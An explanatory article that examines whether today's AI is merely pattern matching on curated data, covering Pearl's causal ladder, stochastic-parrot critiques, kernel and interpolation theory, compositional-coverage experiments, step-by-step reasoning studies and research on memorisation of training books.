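# Is current AI only pattern recognition that depends on curated data and human selection?

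## The claim and how today's systems are built

Most modern artificial intelligence uses machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best-known examples are large language models, which take in text and produce more text, and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to a common description, these systems recognise and repeat patterns in their training data, and can do so only because people have prepared that data. It adds that people also set the goals of training and choose which results to keep. For example, Runestone Academy's *Mythbusting*, a section of an online textbook, teaches that AI systems make statistical associations, that what they learn depends entirely on the data they receive, and that people select the data, the design and the method of evaluation.

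The claim that AI is only pattern recognition that depends on curated data and human selection took its current form in the 2010s, when the most admired systems sorted photographs. It describes those systems very well, so this section begins with them.

### The image classifier

A neural network is a large mathematical formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the usual layout, described by Marcus (2018) in *Deep Learning*, input units represent things like pixels or words, output units represent the possible answers, and layers of "hidden" units connect the two. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of that connection, combines the results, and passes the total on. "Deep" learning means only that there are many such layers.

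Training adjusts the weights. Take a network that is to read handwritten digits. It receives an image of a 2, together with the label "2" that a person attached to it, and at first its answer is no better than a guess. A procedure called back-propagation works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and a second procedure, gradient descent, moves each weight slightly in the helpful direction. The same thing then happens with the next image, and so on through the collection many times over. Writing $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for a measure of error, training looks for the weights that minimise

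$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points is a problem of the same form, with two adjustable numbers (a slope and an intercept). The network that set off the present wave of AI in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories, from a database called ImageNet. According to a reader's note on an annotated copy of Marcus's paper, the whole database contains over 14 million hand-annotated images.

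People made many of the decisions in this system. They chose the thousand categories, and the network can give no answer outside them. They labelled the photographs. They also showed the network each photograph shifted, mirrored and at different brightnesses, because they knew that a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. When the trained network is given a new photograph, it gives the label of the training images that the new one resembles. But nobody gave the network a list of visual features to look for. Even the machine-learning consultant Eric Siegel, a fierce sceptic, grants in *AI is a Big Fat Lie* that the network worked those out on its own.

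In 2019, Siegel generalised from such cases that AI advances only where there are labelled examples. IBM's Watson could win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* because it had 25,000 past questions with their answers. No labelled data existed for "talking like a person", so he concluded that there was no hope of talking computers.

### The critics' case

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, gave the most quoted version of this description. He told an interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He also said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

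Behind the phrase stands a mathematical argument, which Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, set out as a ladder with three levels:

- **Association**, written $P(y\mid x)$: how likely is $y$, given that one has seen $x$? A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
- **Intervention**, written $P(y\mid do(x))$: how likely is $y$ if one brings $x$ about? A shop wants to know what will happen if it doubles the price. Past sales cannot settle this, since earlier price rises may have had causes that also affected demand.
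- **Counterfactuals**, written $P(y_x\mid x',y')$: given what did happen, how likely is $y$ had $x$ been the case instead? Would the headache have gone without the aspirin?

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Under this rule, a network that optimises any property of observed data can answer only questions at the lowest level, because it has information only from that level. A larger network would have the same limit, since the limit comes from the data.

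Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, drew a similar conclusion from experiments. He called deep learning "a statistical technique for classifying patterns" and argued that it does well when a new case falls between known examples (interpolation) and badly when the case lies beyond them (extrapolation). When researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle in the brick-breaking video game Breakout, a network that had played the game failed. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A person, by contrast, can learn a new concept from a one-sentence definition. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Marcus's ten objections with those that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had raised against an earlier generation of AI. A footnote in Marcus's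 paper leaves aside networks that generate images and networks that learn probability distributions as less popular uses of deep learning, but language models, which are now widely used, are networks of the second kind.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender called the phrase one of several attempts to make vivid what these models are. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna also wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against the industry's claims for its products. A 2021 World Economic Forum opinion piece, *The term AI overpromises*,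 gives a blunter, popular version of the idea. It borrows Pearl's ladder, puts current AI on the lowest rung beside laboratory mice, and uses the phrase "monkey see, monkey do".

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues give a more careful account in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They compare language models with print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A language model compresses a large body of writing into something that can produce summaries and new combinations of it, much as a market price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. The models depend on text that people wrote and curated, ratings from tens of thousands of workers, and users' skill in phrasing requests.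 In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that seeing such models as agents in the making is a category error.

Farrell and colleagues make a weaker claim about repetition than the phrase "stochastic parrots" suggests. They expect the models to be least accurate in rare or novel situations, but they also think the models could reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual has noticed.

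### From collected text to an answer

How well this applies to a current chatbot depends on how companies build it, which one of Pearl's own questions can illustrate. A captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not fired?

Long before anyone types the question, the model's developer collects an enormous body of text from web pages, books and computer code, then filters it and removes duplicates, mostly with programs. The collection may well include Pearl's riddle, which appears in the first chapter of *The Book of Why*, his book with Dana Mackenzie. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("rifleman" might become "rifle" and "man"), and replaces each with numbers that a network can process.

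In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights so that the token which did come next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is large whenever the model gave the real continuation a low probability. The New York Times once trained a tiny model this way on a laptop, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, retell the result: random characters at first, then English words in a senseless order, then sentences that were mostly grammatical and still made little sense. At full scale, a model that has read many accounts of shootings, orders and causes will give a high probability to "died" after "the second rifleman fired as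 well, so the prisoner would still have".

Siegel's forecast went wrong here. He was right that the network needs a target for every example, but in running text the next token is the target, so any written page can serve as training data without anyone labelling it.

The pretrained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given the riddle, it might add two more riddles, as if continuing a page of puzzles. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers for it to imitate. Raters compare pairs of answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or code, a program can test the answer and supply the reward. Reasoning models, which have had a lot of this last kind of training, write out intermediate steps before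 they answer. For the riddle, they might write that the captain signals, both men fire, and without the first shot, the second is still enough.

When a user sends a question, the model's weights normally don't change. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

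In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl tells his co-author that he tried the riddle on ChatGPT that year. Its first replies were off topic, such as a warning that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead because either shot was sufficient, and Pearl graded this answer A+. The episode is weak evidence of reasoning because the riddle had been in print for five years, and Pearl knew the solution and could stop prompting when it appeared.

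It did make Pearl revise his argument. He told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold because the data are now text, which can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. The mathematics is still correct, but it assumes data that record only which things occurred together, whereas text also contains people's explanations of why things happen. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths", since a machine that tries out moves collects data on interventions. He still denied that ChatGPT has a causal model, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

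That is a prediction about how models generalise, which experiments can settle. An early study, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, found that methods built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced correct causal arguments more often than the best earlier methods. Both models are long out of date. A high score of this kind also doesn't show whether a model represents causes or has only absorbed a lot of writing about them.

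A language model needs far less labelling per example than the image classifier and has no fixed list of answers, but its post-training adds human judgement that the classifier never had. Self-taught game-playing systems differ even more from the classifier, because they learn by playing against themselves and need no human examples, only the rules.

### Three claims and their tests

The usual description combines three statements that can be true or false separately. The debate over whether language models are "stochastic parrots" has had the same problem. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the critique fails on some readings and holds on others, and that nobody defined it clearly enough to tell which reading was at issue.

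| Claim | What one would observe if it is true | What one would observe if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern matching.** Models answer a new input by its likeness to inputs seen in training. | Accuracy drops as problems move away from the training data, even where the method of solution stays the same. New names or numbers in a familiar problem cause errors. | Accuracy depends on how hard the method is and very little on how familiar the problem looks. Researchers find computations inside the network that also work on unfamiliar inputs. |
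| **Curated data.** Models can do this only because people prepared the data. | Models trained on raw text, or on data that programs made or selected, stay well behind. | Such models catch up, perhaps at a higher cost, or a system becomes skilled without human data. |
| **Human selection.** People decide what counts as success and which results survive. | Improvement stops when people no longer rate answers or choose problems. Published successes are rare picks from a mass of failures. | Systems improve on signals that no person gives case by case. An unsorted sample of output is about as good as the published part. |

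Most of the evidence will fall between the two columns. For instance, curation might make training ten times cheaper without being necessary for it.

Each claim can also be read so weakly that no evidence could refute it. For example, every learner depends on its experience, and every machine has a maker who decided its purpose. If "likeness" can mean any resemblance, any correct answer can count as a match to something in the training data, so the pattern-matching claim needs a formal definition before anyone can test it.

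Not all the critics make all three claims. Pearl's argument concerns pattern matching and would apply equally to uncurated data. Siegel's rule is about labelled data. Farrell and colleagues focus mostly on the human sources of the text and on the raters and users. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A chess program that learned by playing itself needed no human games, but it may still evaluate a position by its similarity to earlier ones. A pupil who learns long division from a carefully chosen textbook depends completely on curated material, but can then divide numbers that aren't in any textbook.

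### Better described than how?

Calling "pattern matching" the better description of a model requires another description to compare it with. As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* introduced an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with the question of whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning. Mitchell holds that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

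One rival description is that models learn general procedures. To add numbers, for example, a network could store many sums and answer new ones by their similarity to those, or it could learn weights that add digit by digit and carry the one. Both methods would do well on ordinary sums, but only the second would stay accurate on numbers unlike any in the training data.

The other rival view rejects the contrast between pattern matching and intelligence. The psychologist Lupyan and the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching is part of intelligence in both people and machines, and that critics who say AI is "merely" matching patterns have taken formal logic as their model of thought. They object to comparing the models with library catalogues because a catalogue cannot translate a language or diagnose a patient. That objection is fair but limited, because Farrell and colleagues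 also compare the models with markets, which do more than store and retrieve information.

Their main evidence is a set of tests with nonsense words. They took ordinary passages, replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words with invented strings, and asked a model to translate the result into English. They kept the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". One passage came from a sports story that ESPN had published the same day, so the model could not have seen it in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", the reporter's exact words. In another test, OpenAI's o3 received a disguised post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, and produced a question about the seasoning MSG in an American shop. When the experimenters restored only the word "Netherlands",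 o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that was otherwise very close to the original.

These examples were chosen as illustrations, and the full results are still to come. The disguise left the numbers in the sports story intact, and they suggested American football. Gemini named the wrong teams and wrote of "steady growth" where the reporter had complained of seven years of "relative mediocrity". "Steady growth" would fit many sports stories, but it reverses the meaning of this one. Gemini could not have produced the translation by stitching together sequences from its training data, because the nonsense words don't appear in any of them. It could have produced both the correct phrases and the mistake by drawing on the story's similarity to thousands of other football stories in sentence structure and typical content.

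## What "pattern matching" means and where its limits lie

Writers on AI use "pattern matching" for at least three different methods, and addition shows how they differ. A lookup system stores the sums in its examples, such as 17 + 25 = 42, and can't answer any others. An interpolation system estimates a missing answer from its neighbours. Given 17 + 25 = 42 and 17 + 27 = 44, it estimates 17 + 26 as 43, halfway between them, which is correct. The same method fails to tell whether 17 + 26 is even, because both neighbouring sums are even and this one is odd. A substitution system can swap "12" and "a dozen" if they always lead to the same result in its examples. It can then answer "a dozen plus 30" if its examples include 12 + 30, even if the wording is unfamiliar. None of the three methods is the general procedure of adding digit by digit.

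Calling a model a lookup table is a much harsher criticism than saying it swaps interchangeable parts, since substituting equals for equals is also a rule of algebra.

### Networks as kernel machines

The mathematical case for interpolation starts from an older kind of program, the kernel machine. It keeps its training examples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and compares every new input $x$ with them:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b.$$

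The kernel $K$ measures similarity, $a_i$ is the weight of example $i$, and $b$ is a constant. A kernel machine that prices houses would add up contributions from known sales, with the most similar houses counting most.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a trained neural network can be written in nearly this form. The proof follows a single training step. Let $f_w(x)$ be the network's output with weights $w$, and let the gradient $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ be the list of how much that output would change if each weight rose slightly. A small step of size $\epsilon$ moves the weights by

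$$\Delta w=-\epsilon\sum_i L'_i\,\nabla_w f_w(x_i),$$

where $L'_i$ is the rate at which the error on example $i$ grows with the network's output for it. The step also changes the output for any other input $x$, by approximately

$$\Delta f_w(x)=-\epsilon\sum_i L'_i\;\nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_w(x_i).$$

The product of the two gradients is large when the same weights affect the outputs for $x$ and $x_i$ in the same direction, so it works as a measure of similarity. Adding up all the training steps gives the final output, which is the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example.

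Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data". He also doubted that they discover new ways to represent the data, since in his view training only selects from features that the network's design has fixed.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support such a strong reading. It defines similarity in terms of the network's weights, so two inputs can count as similar while looking nothing alike. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave's peaks, which count as similar however far apart they are. If a network has learned to carry digits, the examples that shaped the weights it uses for carrying will count as similar to every sum that needs a carry, including very long ones. The formula holds both for this network and for one that stores sums, so it can't be used to tell which of the two a given network is.

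Domingos's result also has technical gaps. In an ordinary kernel machine the weight $a_i$ is fixed, but in his formula it changes with the question, as he notes. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence difficult to interpret. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, measured the error this introduces in practical training, found it significant, and derived an exact version for classifiers. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the formula to the randomised training methods used in practice, for the average output of a smooth network. They stress that the kernel changes during training and comes to depend on the data, so the network learns what counts as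 similar. In a classical kernel machine, the designer chooses that measure in advance.

Courtois and colleagues also tried out the theorem with networks that extrapolated perfectly in simple cases. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its outline, their networks failed on shapes too unlike the training examples. The theorem applies in both cases, so the failure must have another cause.

### Between the old examples or beyond them

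Marcus complained that networks do well between known examples and badly beyond them. In the standard geometric sense, a new point is between the examples if it lies inside their convex hull. If each example is a pin on a board, the convex hull is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the pins. The same definition works in any number of dimensions, such as one for each pixel of an image.

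*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that interpolation almost never happens under this definition. The paper cites a theorem about points scattered evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier points unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small image has several hundred pixels.

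Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so the researchers also ran pictures through a network already trained on ImageNet and kept a random selection of the 512 numbers it uses to represent each one. When they kept 10 numbers, 90 to 95% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. When they kept 30, 14% of handwritten digits did, and at most 1% of the photographs in each of two collections. The network still classifies such pictures well, so its success cannot depend on their being inside the hull.

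That result refutes one version of the pattern-matching claim, that networks work because new inputs lie inside the hull of the training inputs. It doesn't support the idea that networks go beyond their data in the sense Marcus meant, because even a photograph of one more dog is outside the hull without being a new kind of problem.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the hull of the training data had been drawn in the wrong space. Similarly, a village halfway along a curved road between two towns is between them for travellers, but does not lie on the straight line joining them on a map. For small image classifiers with 128 units in their last hidden layer, he trained a second network to compress the activity of those units into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Four or eight numbers were enough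 to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space the great majority of test images lay inside the hull. More accurate classifiers needed fewer numbers. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that common methods of reducing dimensions can make outlying points look enclosed, but a reduction that preserves accuracy has at least kept the information the classifier uses.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that whether a test image lay inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the classifier would get it right. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor. Classifiers were right more often on closer images, and this relationship was strongest in the best classifiers. Interpolation is therefore a fair description of small image networks, provided that distance is measured in a space the network has learned. It is harder to apply to text, because "the dose is safe"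 and "the dose is unsafe" are nearly identical as strings but opposite in meaning, so a model that averaged over neighbouring strings would be of little use.

### Interchangeable parts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, supply a definition made for sequences of tokens. Every input is a sequence of $\ell$ tokens from a finite set $\mathcal X$, a function $f$ gives its one correct answer, and $D$ is the set of inputs in the training data. Choose some positions in the sequence, though not all of them, and call them $I$. Two fragments $a$ and $a'$ that could fill those positions are *functionally $k$-equivalent* if they meet two conditions:

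1. $D$ contains at least $k$ pairs of inputs that are identical outside $I$ and have $a$ at $I$ in one and $a'$ at $I$ in the other.
2. In every such pair in $D$, both inputs have the same answer.

The *substitution graph* contains a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if swapping one fragment for a $k$-equivalent one turns the first into the second. The *$k$-coverage* of $D$ is the set of all inputs connected to an input in $D$ by a chain of these lines. On this definition, pattern matching means getting new answers right through such swaps, so it cannot extend to inputs outside the coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, so one can compute it before training a model.

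In a small example, each input is a question about a person. The first two tokens identify the person, and the third specifies which fact to give. Tom's mother and Bea's aunt are the same woman, Ruth, but her name never appears in the data.

| | Home town | Job | Instrument | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tom, mother** | Leeds | dentist | cello | not in the data |
| **Bea, aunt** | Leeds | dentist | not in the data | not in the data |

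The two fragments share two contexts, home town and job, and the answers agree in both, so the fragments are functionally 2-equivalent. The question "Bea, aunt, instrument" is not in the data, but swapping "Bea, aunt" for "Tom, mother" gives a question that is, with the answer cello, so the new question lies inside coverage. "Bea, aunt, car" lies outside coverage because the only available swap gives "Tom, mother, car", which isn't in the data either.

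The number $k$ sets how many shared contexts a swap requires as evidence. Leeds has many dentists, so the matching rows might describe two different women, and the answer "cello" could then be wrong. If $k$ were 3, the instrument question would fall outside coverage too. A single disagreement, such as a row in which Bea's aunt is a pilot, would rule out the swap for any $k$.

Chang and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks of the same two-step form,

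$$t=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big),$$

with 50 tokens and both functions drawn at random. They trained small language models of the GPT-2 type from scratch. Some test questions combined two steps that the model had met separately but never together. Others needed at least one step that was absent from the training data.

On questions outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. These questions were a control. The functions were random, so there was no rule to discover and no reasoner could have done better, just as nobody could work out Ruth's car from the table. The result confirms that the models had no other source of answers, but it doesn't show whether a network can go beyond coverage when a rule exists.

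With 5,000 training examples, every test question that combined familiar steps was covered at $k=1$, so a perfect substituter would have answered them all. The networks needed about 20,000 examples to do so. When the researchers trained on 10,000 examples and sorted the test questions by the highest $k$ at which each was still covered, accuracy rose with $k$. The networks learned to answer questions with plenty of evidence early in training, while accuracy on those with little evidence improved late, even over 50,000 passes through the data. Chang and colleagues suggest that this dependence on evidence also explains why models do badly on rare combinations of familiar facts.

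They also proved how fast the need for data grows. If $n$ is the number of tokens, a learner that relies on $k$-coverage needs roughly $n^{c}$ examples for the two-step task, with

$$c=2.5-\frac{0.5}{k}.$$

The exponent is therefore between 2 and 2.5. The measured value was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires nearly five times as much data. Three-step tasks had an exponent of 2.58. Increasing the network's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change the exponents.

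Substitution fails when the answer also depends directly on the second token. Suppose the third token asks what the first person calls this woman. Tom says "Mum" and Bea says "Auntie", so the answer depends on both Ruth and the word "mother" or "aunt". The two fragments still pick out the same person, but they are no longer interchangeable. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version, the networks failed to generalise fully even after training on nearly every combination. An extremely long run of 36,000 passes reached 96%, but the network had built separate internal versions of the intermediate result for each value of the second token.

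Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, partly solved this problem. When the researchers trained models to write the intermediate result first ("Ruth" before "cello"), the exponent for three-step tasks fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The data needed for tasks with two, three and five steps then grew at almost the same rate, because each task had become a series of single steps. Chain of thought did not fully resolve path ambiguity. The ambiguous task fell short of perfect accuracy under conditions in which the ordinary two-step task reached it, and the model's internal representations still depended partly on the second token.

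Chang and colleagues name two ways in which a model might answer correctly outside coverage. It could use a general property of a function, such as $a+b$ always equaling $b+a$, or it could reuse one operation in several places. A model that succeeded in either way would refute the pattern-matching claim, and the definition is valuable because it allows such a refutation. The definition is hard to apply to a chatbot, however, because it assumes inputs of fixed length with one right answer, and ordinary text has neither.

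### Pattern recognition and reasoning as a spectrum

Chain of thought helped in those experiments because it let each step depend on less of the preceding text. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) generalize this in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They argue that a model reasons step by step when the next token depends on only a little of the preceding text, and uses pattern recognition instead when it depends on a lot.

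Suppose the next token depends only on the last $c$ tokens. Each new token then moves the model from one stretch of $c$ tokens to the next. For example, if tokens are letters and $c=3$, adding "s" to "cab" leads to "abs". A de Bruijn graph has a point for every such stretch and an arrow for every possible next token. A written solution is a path through this graph from a starting point to an answer. Nadgir and colleagues keep only arrows that lead forward, so no path can loop.

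The gain is that a model can learn the arrows without seeing all the paths. Picture a town where a traveller passes through 20 stages and picks one of three streets at each. There are about 3.5 billion routes but only 60 streets, and someone who knows the streets can follow any route. Let $|E|$ be the number of arrows, and call a path covered if each of its arrows occurs somewhere in the training sample. If the training paths are drawn evenly at random, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the paths satisfies

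$$P_\epsilon\le\frac{|E|}{\epsilon}.$$

Covering 95% of the town's routes takes at most 60/0.05 = 1,200 sample routes, and far fewer in a town this regular. The bound works because an arrow that rarely turns up in the sample lies on few paths, so missing it leaves few paths uncovered. But the bound is useful only when $c$ is small. With 50 tokens, the full graph has 2,500 arrows for $c=1$ and more than 300 million for $c=4$.

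Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, behaved much as the theory predicts. On artificial graphs, the number of training paths they needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows. Some learned to reproduce over 95% of the paths after training on about one in a hundred billion of them. In another test, the researchers relabelled the tokens by a rule that changed with position, which hid the graph without destroying it. The networks then needed as many examples as the more complicated surface form implied, because they learned the visible transitions and missed the simpler structure underneath.

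A second experiment used equations such as $-4(2x+13)+10=-122$. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on solutions in different styles. One style lists only the operations: subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2, then the answer, 10. The other also writes out the new equation after every operation, so each step can be worked out from the equation just before it.

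Models that wrote every equation got 97.3% of the answers right. Models that listed only operations got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% for models that gave the answer with no working. About one in six of the correct answers from the operations-only models came after incorrect working, so the working had little to do with the answer. Length does not explain the difference, because in a similar test on stories, models that kept track of who believed what reached 86.6%, against 43.8% for models that wrote commentary of similar length without fully updating those beliefs.

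Step-by-step models were more vulnerable to errors in their working. When the researchers inserted random operations into it at a rate of 30%, the models that wrote every equation solved 190 problems, while the operations-only models solved 428. An error in one written equation carried into all the later ones, whereas a model that draws on the whole text can ignore a bad line.

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether ordinary models work locally by restricting Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, to the question and its own most recent tokens. It kept 75% of its normal accuracy with a window of 70 tokens on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 400 on harder ones (MATH-500) and 900 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Its correct solutions were typically several times longer than these windows. When given the same number of earlier tokens picked at random instead, it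 kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy, respectively. Recent text evidently contains most of the information used to produce the next step, at least for a mid-sized open model on widely used tests.

Locality is still a weak criterion for reasoning, because a model could pass the sliding-window test by choosing each short step for its resemblance to steps in the training data. When a network combines familiar steps in a new order, Chang and colleagues call it pattern matching, because the result lies inside coverage, while Nadgir and colleagues call much the same ability step-by-step reasoning. Neither theory guarantees that a model will get a step right when the training data contained no steps of that kind.

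### The argument from next-token prediction

Some critics consider such experiments irrelevant because they think a system trained to predict the next token cannot reason, whatever its scores. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) makes this argument formally. It treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token based only on the limited stretch of text the model can take in. Training adjusts this rule to fit the frequencies in the data, and nothing in that goal requires the model to treat logically equivalent texts alike or stay consistent with what its own statements imply. Højer takes reasoning to mean logical and systematic thinking, and concludes that models perform "inference" in the statistical sense but do not reason.

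Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a similar conclusion about abduction, which means inferring a likely explanation from evidence, such as rain from a wet lawn. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a chatbot may list a weak battery and thick oil, then settle on the battery. They argue that it reproduces the usual form and content of such explanations without weighing hypotheses or checking them against the world. They describe the models as stochastic at the core and abductive only in appearance. They answer the objection that newer models work through hidden intermediate steps by arguing that these steps are also tokens, produced by the same mechanism.

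Højer is right that the training goal does not require logic, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a network could still use logic to meet that goal. After "4,817 + 2,965 =", the training goal rewards a high probability for 7,782. The reward is the same whether the network has stored the sum, estimated it from similar sums or carried the digits. Storing every sum becomes impractical as the numbers grow, so a network trained to predict well may learn a procedure instead. Whether it does depends on the network, and researchers have begun to find out by examining the computations inside.

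The equation experiment directly supports this reply. All the fine-tuned models started from the same network and learned to predict tokens. Models trained on one style of text wrote out steps that led to the answer, while models trained on another wrote steps that had little effect on it. If the training goal determined the mechanism, the style of the text could not have made that difference.

The Markov description is also too broad to show that a system only matches patterns. A pocket calculator fits it, with probabilities of 0 and 1, because the calculator has a finite memory and its next state depends only on its present state and the key pressed. A program that checks formal proofs fits it too. The description doesn't specify how a language model gets from the text to the probabilities, which is what the dispute is about.

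On hidden steps, Floridi and colleagues conflate how a model is trained with how it delivers its output. A model that writes one token at a time could be doing many kinds of computation. They also attribute the GPT series' progress to nothing extraordinary beyond scale and broader data. This leaves out training on checkable answers, which does not reward resemblance to existing text.

The part of the argument that holds up is that nothing in a model's training guarantees consistency across all its answers, so a model that adds correctly may still contradict itself elsewhere. Floridi and colleagues make a testable prediction of this kind when they compare a model to a student who has memorised solution templates and may fail when the format changes. Their explanation of a model's successes is harder to test. They suggest that where a model outperforms people, it may have been trained on many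 similar examples, but they give no criterion for "similar" that would allow this to be disproved.

Højer proposes measuring how much a model's probabilities shift when a question is reworded without changing its logic, and how reliably the model draws a conclusion that a given rule allows. He adds that these figures would illustrate only the stability of the kernel. A model whose probabilities never shifted with rewording and that drew every valid conclusion would still, in his terms, be performing inference.

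## What models keep from their training data

A language model stores some of its training text, as a lookup system does. Researchers show this by getting the model to reproduce a passage too long and specific to have appeared by chance. They call the storage "memorisation" and the recovery "extraction".

### Prompting for the next fifty tokens

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a finer version. Instead of a yes or no, it gives the probability that a model picking its tokens at random, in the usual way, would produce the whole continuation:

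$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A product of fifty probabilities is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of 87% per token.

To check whether ordinary predictability could produce such probabilities, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training had ended. In one 2025 novel, no continuation reached a probability of $10^{-15}$, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

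Short passages are less reliable evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, on Wikipedia articles. The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.5% of the passages it had been trained on, and for about 1.8% of comparable passages written later. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 50-token passages from books. Probabilities above a threshold between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book, distinguished training text from similar unseen text. Nobody could extract a passage with such a low probability by repeated prompting, but the model has kept some information about it. The 0.1% threshold in the 2025 study therefore undercounts what models store.

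### Whole books

The 2025 study tested 14 open models on 200 books, starting a new passage about every ten characters. Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. The share varied widely between books. When passages counted as extractable if the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing them, they covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

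Cooper and colleagues then gave the same model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output. It generated nearly all of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The only other input was the next chapter heading, which a program inserted when the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter.

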